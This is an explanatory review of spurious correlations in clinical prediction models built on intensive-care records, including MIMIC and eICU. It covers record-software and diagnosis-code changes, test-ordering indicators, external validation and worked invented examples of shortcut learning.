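# Spurious demographic and device correlations in clinical prediction models trained on intensive-care records

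## Intensive-care databases and what makes a correlation spurious

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death before discharge, sepsis (organ failure from an infection), or the need for drugs to keep blood pressure up. Intensive-care units monitor the sickest patients constantly, so they produce unusually dense data. Researchers have built hundreds of models from this data, most of them using a few public databases. Some models score well partly because of features of the record that have little to do with the illness, such as which software stored a heart rate, whether a doctor ordered a test, or how a finger oxygen sensor reads on darker skin. Here, a correlation between an input and the outcome is *spurious* if it holds in the training data but not reliably where clinicians will use the model.

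### How an intensive-care record comes about

Different parts of the record reach the archive by different routes. Bedside monitors stream heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that collects these values every minute and stores the median for each five-minute period, with no human check. Nurses keep a separate record on a flowsheet, usually in hourly columns. Each value they chart has two time stamps, one for when the measurement applied and one for when staff verified it.

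Laboratory values exist only where a clinician ordered the test. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how one hospital records its other data. Clinicians enter orders for drugs and imaging, and doctors write free-text notes. When nurses give a dose, they scan the barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. Billing codes are added last, when trained coders read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnoses to a hospital stay, so the codes describe the stay in hindsight.

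A *care-process signal* is information in the record that reflects what staff did (ordering, timing, treating, coding) rather than the patient's physiology. The clearest example is a *measurement indicator*, a model input that records whether or how recently staff measured a quantity, but not its value. In practice the two kinds of information arrive together, as when a potassium result reflects both the patient's physiology and someone's decision to measure it.

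### Four databases, three of them from one hospital

MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is a family of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which a laboratory at MIT prepares for release. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per hospital admission. The bedside data in MIMIC-III come from two record systems because the hospital changed software in 2008. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the current release of the successor database, which runs to 2022 and adds emergency-department patients. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the X-ray collection, which also draws on that emergency department.

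The eICU database comes from a Philips telehealth programme in which remote staff monitor intensive-care patients at many hospitals. The Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data does not take part, so the two databases have no hospital in common.

| Database | Source | Years | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One Boston hospital | 2001–2012 | 53,423 adult intensive-care stays of 38,597 patients, plus 7,870 newborns |
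| MIMIC-IV (version 3.1) | The same hospital | 2008–2022 | 94,458 intensive-care stays of 65,366 patients; 364,627 people in all |
| MIMIC-CXR | The same hospital's emergency department | 2011–2016 | 227,835 chest X-ray studies of 65,379 patients |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 2014–2015 | 200,859 unit stays of 139,367 patients |

MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV overlap from 2008 to 2012 but use different patient identifiers, so a researcher who trains a model on one and tests it on the other may be testing on patients from the training set, with no way to identify them. In eICU, documentation varies widely between hospitals. According to Pollard and colleagues, about 27% of the hospitals have no entries in the table of drug infusions and 89% have none for microbiology, so a missing entry there often reflects the hospital's record-keeping rather than the patient's condition.

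Intensive-care research relies heavily on MIMIC, whose data come from Boston. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care, and 344 of them used MIMIC. Only 84 of the 572 included an *external validation*, a test of the finished model on patients from a hospital whose data were not used to build it. Of those 84, 67 used MIMIC to build the model, test it, or both. Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, counted 1,307 clinical studies that used open intensive-care databases up to August 2022. Of these, 905 used MIMIC-III, and 1,186 used only one database.

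Access explains most of this. Merchant recounts in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* that hospitals build their information systems for care and administration, that the data are scattered across those systems, and that academics get little credit for tidying data for other people. Researchers can use MIMIC after taking a training course and signing an agreement, and few other hospitals offer comparable access.

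Intensive-care records must be de-identified before release. US privacy law lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including names, addresses and dates. The MIMIC team shifts each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals within a patient's history and, in MIMIC-III, the time of day, the day of the week and the approximate season. It hides the true year, so two patients with admissions in "2130" may have come to the hospital a decade apart. MIMIC-IV partly restores this information by placing each patient in a three-year band such as 2011–2013. MIMIC-III has no such band, so its users cannot train on early years and test on later ones by date, which would be the natural way to check whether a correlation persists as clinical practice changes. De-identification still leaves much of the care process in the data. MIMIC-IV even includes a coded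 identity for the clinician who ordered each laboratory test.

### An invented example

In this invented example, hospital A admits 1,000 patients, and 100 die. Its doctors order a blood lactate test (lactate often rises when tissues run short of oxygen) only for patients who worry them. Of the 200 patients they test, 80 die; of the other 800, 20 die. Low blood pressure on arrival predicts death less strongly than a lactate order does. It is present in 250 patients, of whom 50 die, and 50 of the other 750 also die. Hospital B's patients have the same blood pressures and the same deaths, but the hospital tests everyone's lactate on arrival.

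Suppose a training program may use only one yes/no input and picks the one that gives the smallest average error at hospital A. A common measure of error is *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each patient's actual outcome, averaged over patients. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. For a patient who died, the loss is 0.7 if the model gave death a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave death 1%.

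| Model built at A | Log loss at A | AUROC at A | Log loss at B | AUROC at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Low blood pressure (20% if yes, 7% if no) | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Lactate ordered (40% if yes, 2.5% if no) | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The program selects the lactate order, which is the right choice at A. At B, the same model assigns 40% to every patient and does worse than a model that uses no information about individual patients. More testing at A would not reveal the problem, because clinicians there order lactate for new patients in the same way. The lactate order has become a *shortcut*, a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. The difference between A and B is an example of *dataset shift*, which is any difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. A realistic model would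 combine both inputs, so it would rely partly on the ordering habit as well as on blood pressure.

*AUROC*, the other measure in the table, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so a model could double every predicted risk without changing its AUROC. *Calibration*, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. The lactate model is perfectly calibrated at A, where 40% of the patients assigned a 40% risk die. At B it predicts 400 deaths, but 100 occur.

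Ranking and calibration can also diverge in real data. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained one model of hospital death on half of a group of 46 eICU hospitals and tested it on each of the others. When they adjusted its predicted risks to the largest test hospital, using increasing numbers of local patients, its AUROC stayed at 0.849 because rescaling does not change how patients are ranked. Published work still tends to favour AUROC. Of 75 sepsis studies in the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, 64 had a usable AUROC or its equivalent and 38 reported calibration. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a public sepsis competition in 2019 in which AUROC fell only slightly at a new hospital, while a score for timely warnings was worse there than if no predictions had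 been made.

### Why a prognostic signal can fail to transfer

The lactate order was spurious, but it still carried information at hospital A, where it stood in for a doctor's bedside judgement, perhaps based on skin colour or confusion that nobody recorded. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, notes that staff may measure two patients with similar values at very different frequencies, and that the difference may reflect clinical concern, a treatment protocol or local monitoring practice. Clinical concern probably tracks risk in most hospitals, whereas a protocol may apply to only one ward. Both can produce the same pattern in the records, and a model trained at a single site has no data to distinguish them.

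Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to treating shortcuts as cheating. They point out that radiologists also want to know who ordered the film and why, and that an algorithm cannot distinguish disease patterns from workflow patterns unless someone builds that distinction in. They add that almost every observation in a record depends on the site to some degree, so removing all the unstable ones could badly harm a model's performance. Their argument seems right for a model used only where it was trained, but it is less reassuring for one moved to another site, which in their usage includes the same hospital a few years later. Using the model can itself change workflow patterns if its predictions alter what doctors order.

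A well-known example is a 1997 model of death from pneumonia. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model estimated how likely patients were to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who could safely go home, and the asthma result was dangerous for that purpose.

*Label leakage* is a more extreme problem, in which the inputs include information that staff recorded after the outcome or because of it. For example, a model may use antibiotics for sepsis to "predict" sepsis that doctors have already recognised. Such information is useless for forecasting, even in the hospital that recorded it.

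### Three claims that need separate evidence

Studies in this area tend to slide between three claims.

The weakest claim is that an attribute can be recovered from the data. Researchers usually show this by training a second model to predict the attribute (a patient's race, the hospital, the make of a scanner) from the inputs. Success shows that the inputs contain this information, but not how a mortality model uses those inputs.

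Showing that a model *uses* the attribute requires evidence from the model itself, typically from altering the attribute or its traces and checking whether the predictions change. The methods differ in how much they can prove. In the invented example, switching the lactate order from no to yes raises one model's predicted risk from 2.5% to 40%. The blood-pressure model's predicted risk does not change, even though that model was built from the same records, in which the order is just as easy to find.

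Showing that the use *does harm elsewhere* requires outcomes from another hospital, a later period or another group of patients, and a comparison with how a model lacking the signal would have performed there. At hospital B that comparison is 0.55 against 0.31. The same shortcut would work well at a third hospital with A's ordering habits. If the concern is a *protected attribute* (a characteristic such as race, sex, age or insurance status across which unequal performance matters), the harm may fall on one group inside the training hospital even when average performance looks fine.

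### Other reasons why performance falls at a new hospital

A drop in performance at a new hospital is often the first sign of a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that there is one. In the studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues could compare, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average in external data, and by more than 0.05 in about half of them. But in 5.5% it rose by more than 0.05, which losing a shortcut can hardly explain. The reviewers suspect differences in case mix, the blend of patients that a hospital treats.

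A change in case mix alone can affect a model's performance. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from age and diabetes and is moved from general practice to a diabetes clinic. Everyone in the clinic has diabetes, so that input no longer distinguishes patients, and ranking them by risk becomes harder even if every predicted risk is still correct. By contrast, a diagnostic model that uses brain scans may rank patients as well as before when it is moved to a stroke centre, but predict risks that are too low because strokes are more common there.

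The effect can be large even within one hospital. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a model trained on a hospital's general patients to predict readmission within 30 days fell from 70% accuracy to 53% on patients with heart failure. The analysis attributed most of the drop to the different mix of patients.

Definitions also change. Lasko and colleagues attribute part of the drop in performance of a sepsis model sold by the record-system company Epic to the evaluators' more careful definition of sepsis. They also list ordinary causes such as different codes for equivalent laboratory tests, mislabelled units, and overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns that would not recur even at the original site. Some inputs have no counterpart in the new database. Pike had to remove ventilation status when moving models from MIMIC to eICU,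 because eICU had no comparable definition of a ventilation episode.

Outcomes may also be missing for some patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines eICU outcomes that are known only if a clinician ordered the relevant blood test, so a model can be scored only on a selected group of patients. Correcting for that selection alone, or for case mix alone, can misstate how the model would perform on all patients.

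Model performance can also vary simply because hospitals differ. Johnson and colleagues' single model had an AUROC between 0.688 and 0.933 across the hospitals held out for testing, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43. The model's inputs included no explicit treatment data, and the researchers identified no shortcut.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcome. A shortcut that no longer holds should usually show up in the second part, since an order for lactate carries a 40% risk of death at site A and a 10% risk at site B. A new definition of the outcome would show up there too, so identifying a shortcut also requires tracing the change to a particular input and checking that the model depends on it.

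## The 2008 change of record software in MIMIC-III

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess replaced its Philips charting system, CareVue, with MetaVision. MIMIC-III labels each charted quantity with an item number that comes from the software, so the same quantity has different numbers before and after the switch. Heart rate is item 211 in CareVue records and item 220045 in MetaVision records. White blood cell count has three item numbers in CareVue and one in MetaVision. After the switch, a model trained on CareVue records that treats each item number as a separate input would stop receiving item 211 and would receive heart rate as an unfamiliar input instead.

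In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) measured how much the software change matters. The public data show which of the two systems recorded a stay, but not the year, so the group signed a Limited Data Use Agreement that gave them restricted access to the true year of care. They could then train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones, as a hospital would in practice.

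### How the test worked

The cohort was 21,877 first intensive-care stays of patients over 15, each lasting at least 36 hours. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict either death in the unit (7.4% of patients) or a stay of more than three days (47.1%). The 36-hour minimum left at least 12 hours between the prediction and the outcome.

The inputs were seven demographic columns for sex and race, and hourly averages of 181 laboratory results and vital signs. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing. The researchers carried the last value forward and added indicators for whether staff measured each item in that hour and how long it had been since the last measurement.

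They prepared these data in four ways. The first version kept all 181 item numbers separate. The second reduced 543 numbers per hour to 68 using principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses many columns into a few weighted sums. The third grouped items automatically by matching their text labels to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. For the fourth, they used expert knowledge to sort the 181 items by hand into 68 clinical concepts, converting units and averaging the values. One concept combines the two heart-rate items, and another combines glucose from finger-stick, serum and whole-blood tests.

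The four model types were logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a standard LSTM and GRU-D. The last two are neural networks that read the hours in order, and GRU-D is designed for data with many gaps. The researchers trained each model on data from 2001–2002 only, from the year before each test year, or from all earlier years. For comparison, they also used the conventional random split, which ignores dates.

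### Results with and without true dates

The table gives AUROC for predicting death in intensive care. The yearly averages and largest falls come from models trained on all earlier years. The largest fall is the difference in AUROC between the first test year, 2003, and the worst later year.

| Model | Raw: random split | Raw: yearly average | Raw: largest fall | Grouped: random split | Grouped: yearly average | Grouped: largest fall |
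|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With raw item numbers, performance dropped sharply at the 2008 switch. For a random forest trained only on CareVue years, a MetaVision patient's heart rate appears to be missing. Adding new data each year helped slowly because older records still made up most of the training set. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of MetaVision data. *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), a short forerunner of the study, reports that performance still dropped suddenly during the changeover when models were retrained on the previous year alone.

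A random split hides the problem because it puts patients from both systems into both the training and the test set. The model therefore learns both sets of item numbers, which a model trained before the switch could not do. The random forest on raw inputs scored 0.82 with a random split but averaged 0.76 across the yearly tests. Expert grouping almost closed this gap for the random forest, but the LSTM with expert grouping still scored 0.07 higher on the random split than its yearly average. Some of that gap may reflect the smaller training sets available for the early test years. Most published MIMIC-III benchmarks used random splits, so their scores probably overstate how well the models would do on future patients, by an amount that depends on the model and the inputs.

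Predictions of length of stay were less affected. The random forest lost up to 0.10 with raw items and up to 0.03 with grouped items, while GRU-D lost only 0.01 with raw items.

These results come close to showing that the models use the item numbers. Performance fell when the numbers changed, and most of the fall disappeared when experts mapped old and new numbers to the same input. But this grouping also reduced the share of missing values to 78%, and it raised logistic regression's score from 0.71 to 0.85 on random splits, where the training data already included both systems. Some of the benefit of grouping must therefore come from denser inputs.

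Each of the 68 grouped concepts kept its measurement indicators, so a model trained on them could still learn from local habits of testing and charting. These habits also changed over time, as when staff began to record one blood-pressure item much more often in 2004, four years before the software switch.

In the invented lactate example, the order was still available at hospital B but had lost its meaning. Here, heart rate presumably predicted death about as well after 2008 as before, but the model could no longer identify it in the records. A few stable inputs can provide much of the predictive performance on this task. *Rethinking clinical prediction* reports that the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of consciousness, kept an AUROC above 0.77 on its own for as long as staff recorded it. That is about as good as the yearly average of a random forest given all 181 raw items.

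Nestor and colleagues also broke the results down by patient group. GRU-D's performance declined more slowly for patients with private insurance than for those on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes, although the model did not use insurance as an input. Results for smaller groups varied erratically from year to year, so this is weak evidence of unequal harm.

### Why PCA and automatic grouping helped less

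PCA combines columns that vary together in the training data. Before 2008 the MetaVision columns are empty, and even afterwards hardly any patient has both heart-rate items, so PCA has no basis for treating them as the same quantity. PCA did worse than the raw items in the yearly tests, but on random splits it raised logistic regression's score from 0.71 to 0.79, so a researcher without the true dates might well have chosen it.

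Text labels do offer a way to connect the two systems. Gong and colleagues tried this in 2017, in work that Naumann (2018) reproduces in his thesis, *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks*. They trained logistic regression on patients from one system and tested it on patients from the other, with 18,244 patients in CareVue and 12,701 in MetaVision, leaving out 120 whose stays spanned the switch. The inputs were an established severity score and a count of how often each item appeared in the first 24 hours, without the numerical results. (A 2026 study of measurement timing, discussed later, moves models between the same two systems.)

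In predicting stays longer than 11.3 days, a model trained on CareVue records and applied to MetaVision records had an AUROC of 0.70 with its original items, 0.74 with only the items that both systems shared, and 0.77 with automatically matched concepts. The gains in predicting hospital death were smaller, in some cases only about 0.01. Within a single system, replacing items with concepts lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01.

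The matching was messy, however. CareVue let staff type their own item descriptions, so the labels contained typos and inconsistent abbreviations. The matching software was built for full clinical notes, and a short label gave it little context. For "ankle brachial index left" it found five concepts, including "ankle" and "index" separately. Gong and colleagues kept the longest matches, "ankle brachial index" and "left", but a concept such as "left" can still pool unrelated items. This may do little harm when the inputs are counts, but more when they are measured values. Nestor and colleagues tested models on measured values and found that automatic grouping partly protected logistic regression and GRU-D but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover.

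Grouping by experts worked better because they had decided which items measured the same thing. But the groups apply only to MIMIC, so another hospital would need its own clinicians to repeat the work.

### A second change of codes, in 2015

The three-year bands in MIMIC-IV allow a rougher version of this test without a special agreement. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) follows a typical design. It develops its model on stays from 2008–2016 and holds back 6,142 stays from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022. The bands are approximate, since an admission can fall in a year just outside its patient's band. In *PORTER*, Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026) assign each patient an arbitrary year within the band, train on data up to 2016, tune on 2017 and test on later years. The split between training and later patients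 follows the bands, but the split between tuning and test patients falls inside a band, so it gives little information about which patients came first.

*AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), a collaboration between MIT researchers and the news outlet STAT, tested sepsis models across these bands. The researchers trained the models on data from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis six hours ahead. They had no access to commercial models, so they built their own from the published input lists of two companies, Epic and Dascena. Epic's list has more than 40 inputs, including laboratory results, drug orders and chronic diagnoses. Dascena's has six vital signs and age. The table shows AUROC for logistic regression and for a recurrent neural network, which reads the hourly data in sequence.

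| Inputs and model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic list, recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic list, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| The same without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena list, recurrent network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
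| Dascena list, logistic regression | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 |

The main cause of the fall from 0.729 to 0.525 was another change of codes. In October 2015 the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes. Nine of the Epic-style inputs, including diabetes, obesity and heart failure, relied on these codes, and the 2008–2010 training data contained only the old ones. When the researchers removed the nine inputs and retrained the network, its fall shrank from 0.204 to 0.045. The inputs had added almost nothing on a random split, where the network scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them.

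This explanation fits the recurrent network but not the logistic regression, which lost about 0.08 with or without the codes. Something else must have changed too, and the researchers point to microbiology sampling. By 2017–2019, staff were taking fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and the average recorded onset of sepsis had moved from 9 hours to 12. The study defines sepsis partly by when clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, so a change in sampling practice changes the recorded outcome. The evidence for this cause is weaker, because the researchers plotted the trends but did not test their effect on the models.

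The analysis does not measure the performance of Epic's own product, which may combine the inputs differently. It also leaves out any retraining a hospital might do.

### Newer models pretrained on records

Much recent work uses *foundation models*, which first learn general patterns from large numbers of records and are then used for many prediction tasks. The input is typically a patient's history as a sequence of tokens, each representing an event such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result in a certain range, and the model learns by predicting the next token. Most have a fixed vocabulary of tokens, so a new code causes the same problem as in 2008.

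In the *PORTER* study, Guo and colleagues pretrained a fixed-vocabulary model at a children's hospital in Toronto and applied it to MIMIC-IV. They had converted both sets of records to OMOP, a common data format with standard vocabularies, but the model still discarded 69% of MIMIC events because it had no token for them. Its mean AUROC over 36 tasks was 0.810, compared with 0.848 for a model pretrained on MIMIC. PORTER, which represents each event by its text description, reached 0.823. The fixed-vocabulary model's loss is surprisingly small given that it discarded most of its input, but the researchers refitted the final prediction step on MIMIC patients, so this was not a strict external validation.

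The populations also differ, since one hospital treats children and the other adults. A second test avoids this by keeping the same Toronto patients and outcomes and changing only the event names, from standard terms to the hospital's own. The fixed-vocabulary model could not run on the renamed records. PORTER's AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a model trained on the local names. With random codes in place of the text descriptions, the renaming cut AUROC from 0.879 to 0.780. That version still received the numerical values and timing of events, which seem to carry much of the predictive information without the names.

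Standard vocabularies reduce the mismatch but don't remove it. *MedRep* (2025) compares three sources in OMOP format and finds that MIMIC-IV's vocabulary lacks 19% of the concept codes in patient histories from EHRSHOT, a US benchmark, and 36% of those from a hospital in Seoul. MIMIC-IV also mixes the two ICD revisions. *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality in heart failure* (2025) had to translate MIMIC-IV's diagnoses, drugs and procedures into the vocabularies used by a model trained on UK records before applying that model. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, likewise converted 99,884 Italian admissions to OMOP to test a US-trained model.

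Language models can now do some of the matching that experts did by hand in 2019. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) uses a language model to match each code to its closest standard equivalent, with a confidence score and a short reason. Training and evaluation use the same resulting dictionary, so any wrong match affects both.

Hospitals that use the same codes can still have different working practices. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to record the stages of a laboratory test (order, specimen collection and result) as separate events. The effect was specific to the institution, and MIMIC has no equivalent information. In *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025), a model trained on MIMIC lost much of its predictive power at a second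 medical centre for every outcome except death during the same admission. Further training on MIMIC outcomes reduced the loss, which suggests that unfamiliar codes were not the only problem.

Other studies avoid the problem by training separately at each site. Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, report gains on MIMIC-IV, eICU and a Korean surgical database, but they build a new vocabulary and train a new model for each. Their results support the training method in several settings but do not show whether a trained model would still work if the codes changed.

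## Test ordering as a predictor of vasopressor use in Boston and Memphis

Ordering habits like those in the invented lactate example can affect a model even when hospitals use the same codes.

### What an order predicts without its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well these habits predict survival. They studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year, 2005–2006. Neither hospital supplies the MIMIC data, and most of the patients were not in intensive care. The study counted patients as surviving if their records listed them as alive three years after that year ended.

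For each of 272 common laboratory tests, the researchers picked one order per patient at random. They then compared models that used the result (its value and any "high" or "low" flag) with models that used the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind). Every model also included age, sex and race.

For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of its result. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which were associated with a lower risk of death, included cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

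The timing of a white blood cell count can strongly predict survival. Patients with a normal count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Survival was also low, at 78.9%, among patients who had a normal count less than a day after their previous test.

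The researchers could model two consecutive results for 210 tests. For 36 of these, neither the results nor the timing predicted survival better than age, sex and race did. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of the other 174. Much of this advantage came from the interval between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 tests, compared with 56 for the result's value. When the models used only one order per patient, and so had no interval, the value was the best predictor about as often as the hour was (106 and 104 of 248 tests).

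These models were deliberately simple, using one kind of test at a time, so the comparison does not show that timing would predict better than a full set of results. Some of the signal also reflects where patients were, because early-morning tests are more common among inpatients, but controlling for this did not remove the association. Agniel and colleagues did not test their models elsewhere, and they warned that a more complete model might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied. *Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) examined the same question for deaths in US intensive-care units.

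### Three groups of patients in two cities

In *Generalization in Clinical Prediction Models*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2021) tested whether such signals still work at another hospital. They predicted when patients would start *vasopressors*, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually try intravenous fluids first, so starting a vasopressor often means a patient is getting worse.

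The Boston data came from MIMIC-III and covered 2008–2012, after the hospital had changed its record software. The Memphis data came from Methodist LeBonheur Healthcare and covered July 2016 to April 2018. The study excluded patients who received vasopressors in their first six hours.

| Cohort | Admissions | Received vasopressors | AUROC at home, four hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston intensive care | 12,999 | 1,499 (11.5%) | 0.889 |
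| Memphis intensive care | 2,137 | 265 (12.4%) | 0.822 |
| Memphis general wards | 59,750 | 539 (0.9%) | 0.862 |

The researchers used logistic regression to see what each input contributed. They included 62 physiological inputs: age, 30 vital signs and laboratory results, and the square of each, which lets both very low and very high values raise the predicted risk. They replaced missing values with ones from the normal range. Another 35 inputs, the measurement indicators, recorded whether staff had measured something in the past hour, in the past eight hours or at all.

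For each cohort and each hour from 1 to 12 hours ahead, they fitted three models, one with the physiological inputs, one with the indicators and one with both. They then applied every model to all three cohorts. The table shows AUROCs for the combined models on the same patients used to fit them. These values are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, especially for Memphis intensive care, which had 265 cases.

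### Results away from home

The combined models always did best when tested on the cohort they were trained on. In Boston, the indicators alone ranked patients about as well as the physiological inputs did less than six hours before vasopressors were started. The Boston indicator-only models often did no better than chance in Memphis. Indicator-only models from the other cohorts also generally did worst when tested on cohorts they were not trained on.

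Models that combined test-ordering indicators with physiology beat physiology-only models in 21 of 24 comparisons when transferred between the two Memphis cohorts, but in only 2 of 24 when transferred from Boston to Memphis. The Memphis cohorts share a hospital system and probably many working practices, so ordering patterns that a model learns from ward data can still be informative in intensive care.

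This is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in performance alone, because the models being compared have the same patients, outcome and physiological inputs and differ only in whether they include the indicators. The coefficients also suggest a shortcut. Five indicators had significantly opposite effects in different cohorts, raising predicted risk in one and lowering it in another, and every case involved a Boston model.

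Local practice also affected the physiological inputs. The physiology-only models had six significant reversals of this kind, all involving Boston. The Boston model had also learned an implausible relation between mean arterial pressure and risk. When the researchers added the indicators, the six reversals fell to two and the pressure relation was corrected, so that low blood pressure raised the predicted risk.

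### Fitting with the indicators, then ignoring them

This suggested a remedy, which the researchers tried after seeing the main results. They fitted the combined model as before but predicted using only its physiological part, ignoring the indicators. When models trained in Boston were tested in Memphis, this version consistently beat the full combined model. It often beat the physiology-only model too, although both use the same inputs when predicting. In Boston, it did slightly worse than either.

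The indicators help because including them during fitting changes the other inputs' coefficients. In a linear regression, leaving out an indicator changes another input's coefficient from β to β + γδ, where β is the input's coefficient with the indicator included, γ is the indicator's own coefficient, and δ measures how strongly the indicator varies with the input. Logistic regression behaves similarly, though the formula is not exact. Both γ and δ depend on local practice, so β is more likely than β + γδ to hold at another hospital.

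In an invented example, a hospital records blood pressure for 400 of its 1,000 patients, mostly the sicker ones. Of these, 100 have low pressure, 200 normal and 100 high, and 30%, 20% and 10% of the three groups, respectively, later need vasopressors. Only 2% of the 600 unrecorded patients need them, and the model's builders fill in a normal pressure for all 600. At a second hospital, the recorded patients have the same mix of pressures and the same risk at each pressure, but the hospital records a random half of all its patients, so 20% of the unrecorded ones need vasopressors too.

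| Pressure in the record | No indicator | Indicator used throughout | Indicator ignored when predicting | True rate, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Normal | 6.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Not recorded | 6.5% | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC, first hospital | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 | |
| AUROC, second hospital | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 | |

Without an indicator for whether pressure was recorded, the model cannot distinguish a measured normal pressure from a filled-in one. It assigns both groups their average risk of 6.5%, which makes high pressure look more dangerous than normal pressure. With the indicator, the model learns the effect of pressure only from patients whose pressure was recorded. Keeping the indicator at the second hospital would cause a different error, because the model would assign low risk to every patient without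 a recorded pressure.

Real models have many overlapping inputs, so the separation is never this clean. Ignoring part of a fitted formula can also raise or lower the predicted risks overall, so a hospital using this method would need to recalibrate the model on its own patients.

### Lactate in the two cities

The study's patient summary counts the patients in Boston and Memphis who had a lactate measurement in their first 24 hours, and it shows that the two cities used the test differently. The other figures below are calculated from those counts.

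| | Boston intensive care | Memphis intensive care | Memphis wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate measured, later vasopressors | 84.6% | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Lactate measured, no vasopressors | 63.3% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| Effect of a missing lactate on the odds | × 0.42 | × 0.89 | × 0.92 |
| Effect of a measured lactate on the odds | × 1.3 | × 2.0 | × 10 |
| Vasopressor rate if lactate missing | 5.2% | 11.2% | 0.8% |

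The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A missing lactate multiplies the odds of vasopressor use by the share of vasopressor patients without a measurement divided by the share of other patients without one. In Boston this ratio is 15.4% divided by 36.7%, or about 0.42, so a missing lactate cuts the odds by more than half. In Memphis intensive care it is 80.4% divided by 90.1%, or about 0.89. Few patients there had the test, so a missing result changes the odds only slightly.

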